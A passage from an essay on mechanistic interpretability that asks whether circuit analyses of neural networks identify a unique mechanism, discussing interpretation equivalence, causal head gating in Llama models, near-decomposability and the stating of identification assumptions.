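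This is good evidence that rare words don't have their own copying mechanism, but weaker evidence that the circuits are interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on the rarer words scored 92.1 per cent on the more common ones, but circuits found on the more common words scored only 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because the rare-word circuits keep more connections. They also copied internal states between prompts from different bands, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time. But they did this at the last word, and it worked best in late layers, where the network may already have found the answer. The result shows that the answer has the same format for rare and common words, but is weaker evidence about how the network reached it.

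### When are two interpretations the same?

Rival descriptions are a problem only if they really differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that they correctly describe the same networks.

Whether a network fits an interpretation depends on which matches between neurons and gates we allow. In the XOR network above, two of the three readings have one OR neuron and one AND neuron. If we may swap the labels $p$ and $q$, these two have the same implementations, so the definition counts them as one interpretation. The copying reading still counts as a second, because a network whose hidden neurons were strict OR and AND gates would not fit it.

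A researcher can't examine every implementation, so Sun and Toneva approximate. Given two models, they make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then measure how well a linear map converts one model's internal representations into another's. In each round they check, for both models in turn, whether a variant of the model is at least as close to it as the rival model is. If $s$ is the number of times the variant wins in $n$ rounds, the score is

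$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

When the two models have the same interpretation, the variant should win about half of the comparisons. There are two comparisons per round, so $s/n$ and congruity are both about 1. If the variant always wins, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0.

They checked the score on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that count duplicates, and built 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected how similar two algorithms are.

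On the IOI task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. But GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in design and training data, which could make their representations differ whatever algorithm they use. Two cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why. The procedure also requires a circuit that has already been identified, because the circuit determines which components may be altered, so any doubt about the circuit extends to the score. GPT-2 small and medium also score as alike, although their negative movers have opposite effects on the task.

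Sun and Toneva prove that if two interpretations are close, the models' representations must be fairly close too. The converse holds only if the possible implementations of each interpretation vary little. Similar representations are therefore poor evidence of a common mechanism when the description is so coarse that almost any network fits it.

### Do networks come apart into parts?

All of this assumes that a network divides into parts. In 1962 Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. One of his illustrations is heat in a building. For example, a thick wall might separate two equal rooms, each divided into two cubicles by a thin partition. If the cubicles in one room start at 10 and 20 degrees and those in the other at 30 and 40, the rooms settle near 15 and 35 degrees within minutes, and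 both approach 25 over many hours. For the first few minutes, we can understand each room without the other. After that, each room affects the other only through its average temperature.

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson developed the idea of near-decomposability in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). They argued that scientists looking for a mechanism usually start by assuming it, because it lets them study one part at a time. The assumption can be wrong. In an integrated system, the parts influence one another so much that what each part does depends on the rest, and the explanation depends mostly on how the parts are organized.

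A transformer's design doesn't guarantee near-decomposability, because every head reads from and writes to the same residual stream. In the IOI circuit, for example, the Name Movers and their backups interact strongly.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, looked at such dependence across whole models. They multiplied the output of each head by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 and left the model's weights alone. They then adjusted all the gates together to minimise

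$$-\sum \log P(y \mid x; G) - \lambda \sum_{h} \sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

The first term is small when the model, with gates $G$, gives the right text $y$ a high probability after prompt $x$. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the value of head $h$'s gate, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them shut. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays open even when $\lambda$ is negative, "interfering" if its gate stays shut even when $\lambda$ is positive, and irrelevant if its gate opens or shuts according to the sign of $\lambda$.

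They did this ten times, with different random seeds, for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Task | Heads that facilitated every time (%) | Heads that facilitated at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5 | 67.9–72.8 |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7 | 56.6–75.4 |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3 | 74.4–81.1 |

Hardly any head was always needed for the syntax questions, but about 70 per cent were needed at some point. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small sets of heads, each enough for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. The syntax figures support the second conclusion. Between 51 and 59 per cent of heads also interfered at least once, so at least 19 per cent of the heads in each model must have both facilitated and interfered during the ten runs.

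Some of this variation may come from the fitting procedure. "Every time" and "at least once" are the two most extreme ways to summarise ten runs, and a gate near the 0.5 cut-off could change category by chance. The syntax set also combines different problems, so it isn't one phenomenon in the mechanists' sense. If the questions don't all need the same computation, a variable set of heads is less surprising.

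Another of their experiments found that the heads a model uses to learn a task from instructions are partly separable from those it uses to learn from examples in the prompt. The researchers used five word tasks to fit gates that would disrupt performance in one format and spare it in the other, then tested the gates on a sixth. With gates meant to spare examples, accuracy on forming plurals fell from 98 to 92 per cent with examples and from 98 to 0 per cent with instructions. The separation was poorer with gates meant to spare instructions, as accuracy with instructions still fell from 98 to 21 per cent. Across the six tasks, performance in the spared format held up on three for instructions and four for examples. Near-decomposability would lead us to expect this partial separation, although the same models look much less orderly when we examine single heads.

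### Will more tests find the right decomposition?

One response to rival decompositions is that only one is right and better experiments will reveal which. Watson's account of protein synthesis, for example, fitted the evidence of 1954, but later experiments showed that it was false. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

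A new kind of test separates the readings of the XOR network. If we copy in $p = 1$ from the input 0, 1 and $q = 3$ from the input 1, 1, the output is 2, which we can count as on. If $p$ were OR and $q$ were AND, both gates would be on and the output would be off, so this reading fails. With $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, the copying reading has both gates off and predicts 0, but the output is 1. With $p = q = 1$, the remaining reading has $p$ off and $q$ on and predicts 1, but the output is 0. The test therefore rejects all three logic-gate readings. The accurate description is that the neurons hold two weighted sums, which the last step compares.

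In the network that Méloux and colleagues studied, 159 mappings passed the intervention tests, and simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments either. They suggest a stricter standard, requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. This would rule out many circuits that are merely sufficient. But if two descriptions agreed about the result of every possible intervention, no further test could uncover a hidden fact to decide between them, because a network's weights and activations can all be inspected. A biologist with two rival theories, by contrast, usually lacks some measurement.

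Some apparently rival decompositions may describe duplicate parts of one mechanism, which Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion is meant to detect. The 75 copying circuits in Pythia don't look like independent duplicates, because removing any one of them cut accuracy to less than half a per cent, whereas a complete second route would have kept the model working.

### Is the mechanism what the circuits have in common?

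Another answer is to treat the differences between circuits as noise and their common part as the mechanism. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most of them find. This works well for the copying circuits, whose common part contains heads with known activities.

It is hard to choose how much agreement to require. In the largest model, the connections found in all five conditions kept only 14 per cent of the circuits' accuracy, while those found in three or more kept nearly all of it. Agreement is also trivial if the description is coarse enough. On all 45,543 explanations of the small network, it computes XOR, but that is the phenomenon and not its mechanism. A sensible rule is to use the finest level of detail at which repeated searches agree, and to check that known differences are still visible at that level, as they were in the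 transformers with two rules. We must also be able to say what the components of the common part do. The logic-gate readings have no gate in common once we fix which neuron is which, so this approach finds no common mechanism for that network.

### Can several decompositions be correct?

Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true set of parts, so they would expect several decompositions to be correct for different purposes. Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one thing when they answer different questions or describe different levels. That doesn't apply here, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the level the same. They do consider a more pragmatic position, that an explanation need not be unique as long as it supports prediction and control. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics,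 which start from different quantities and predict the same experimental results.

The comparison is reassuring only when the rival decompositions predict the same experimental results. The logic-gate readings predict different results when $p$ and $q$ come from different inputs. Someone who wants to intervene on the network has to know which reading predicts correctly, and their purpose can't settle that. If a description by heads and a description by features both predict correctly, it is reasonable to choose between them according to purpose.

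### Or is there no mechanism?

Head gating offers the best support for the most pessimistic conclusion, that such networks contain no mechanisms in the philosophers' sense, but it doesn't prove that conclusion. A head that helps in one arrangement and interferes in another seems to have no fixed job. On Machamer and colleagues' view, though, a part's role can change while its activity stays the same. A head might copy a word in both arrangements, which helps when another head points it to the right word and interferes otherwise. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show what a head computes, so it can't determine whether the activity changed.

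Even an integrated system could be a mechanism under Glennan's minimal definition. Showing that a behaviour has no mechanism would require showing that no division of the network, at any grain, gives parts with stable activities. Nobody has done this, and copying is a clear counterexample to the general claim that behaviours have no mechanism. But nobody has yet shown that a mixed collection such as the syntax questions has a single mechanism.

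### Stating the assumptions

If the tests can't always single out one circuit, researchers should state their assumptions when they claim to have found one. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow this norm from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect routinely state the assumptions under which their data would identify it. They want interpretability researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy for identifying the cause, list the assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. Activation patching assumes, among other things, that the circuit contains every causal pathway, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the metric captures the behaviour in question. A faithfulness score records the result of an experiment, but we need such assumptions to explain why that result supports this mechanism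 and no other.

To see how common the practice is, they audited ten well-known papers.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions in a section of their own? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could show an assumption to be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it use a validation score in place of stated assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that separated validation from identification were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu picked the papers themselves and one person did the coding, so we can't tell from the counts how common the problem is. Some of the verdicts look harsh. Lin and Liu record no test of an assumption in the IOI paper, but Wang and colleagues' search for failures of completeness is a test of whether the circuit contains every pathway, even if they didn't call it one.

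In a larger audit, two coders also found no section on identification assumptions in any of 30 papers. This adds little evidence, because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which could not show whether the full paper had one. The coders agreed in only 57 per cent of cases on how much each paper disclosed.

Joshi and colleagues ask for something similar but put more weight on matching each claim to its evidence. If refusal can be predicted from a layer's activations, that supports the claim that the information is there. If changing the activations changes refusals, that supports a claim about that intervention on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that this is *the* mechanism of refusal. Similarly, they say, ablating a circuit demonstrates an effect but is "not yet a unique localisation". They want researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions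 they are considering, and the equivalence class, meaning the set of hypotheses that can't be distinguished using their evidence.

A paper that reported the equivalence class would describe a family of circuits and the tests they have passed, rather than presenting a single circuit as "the IOI circuit". The family would include the original 26 heads and the larger version that reproduces more of the model's errors.
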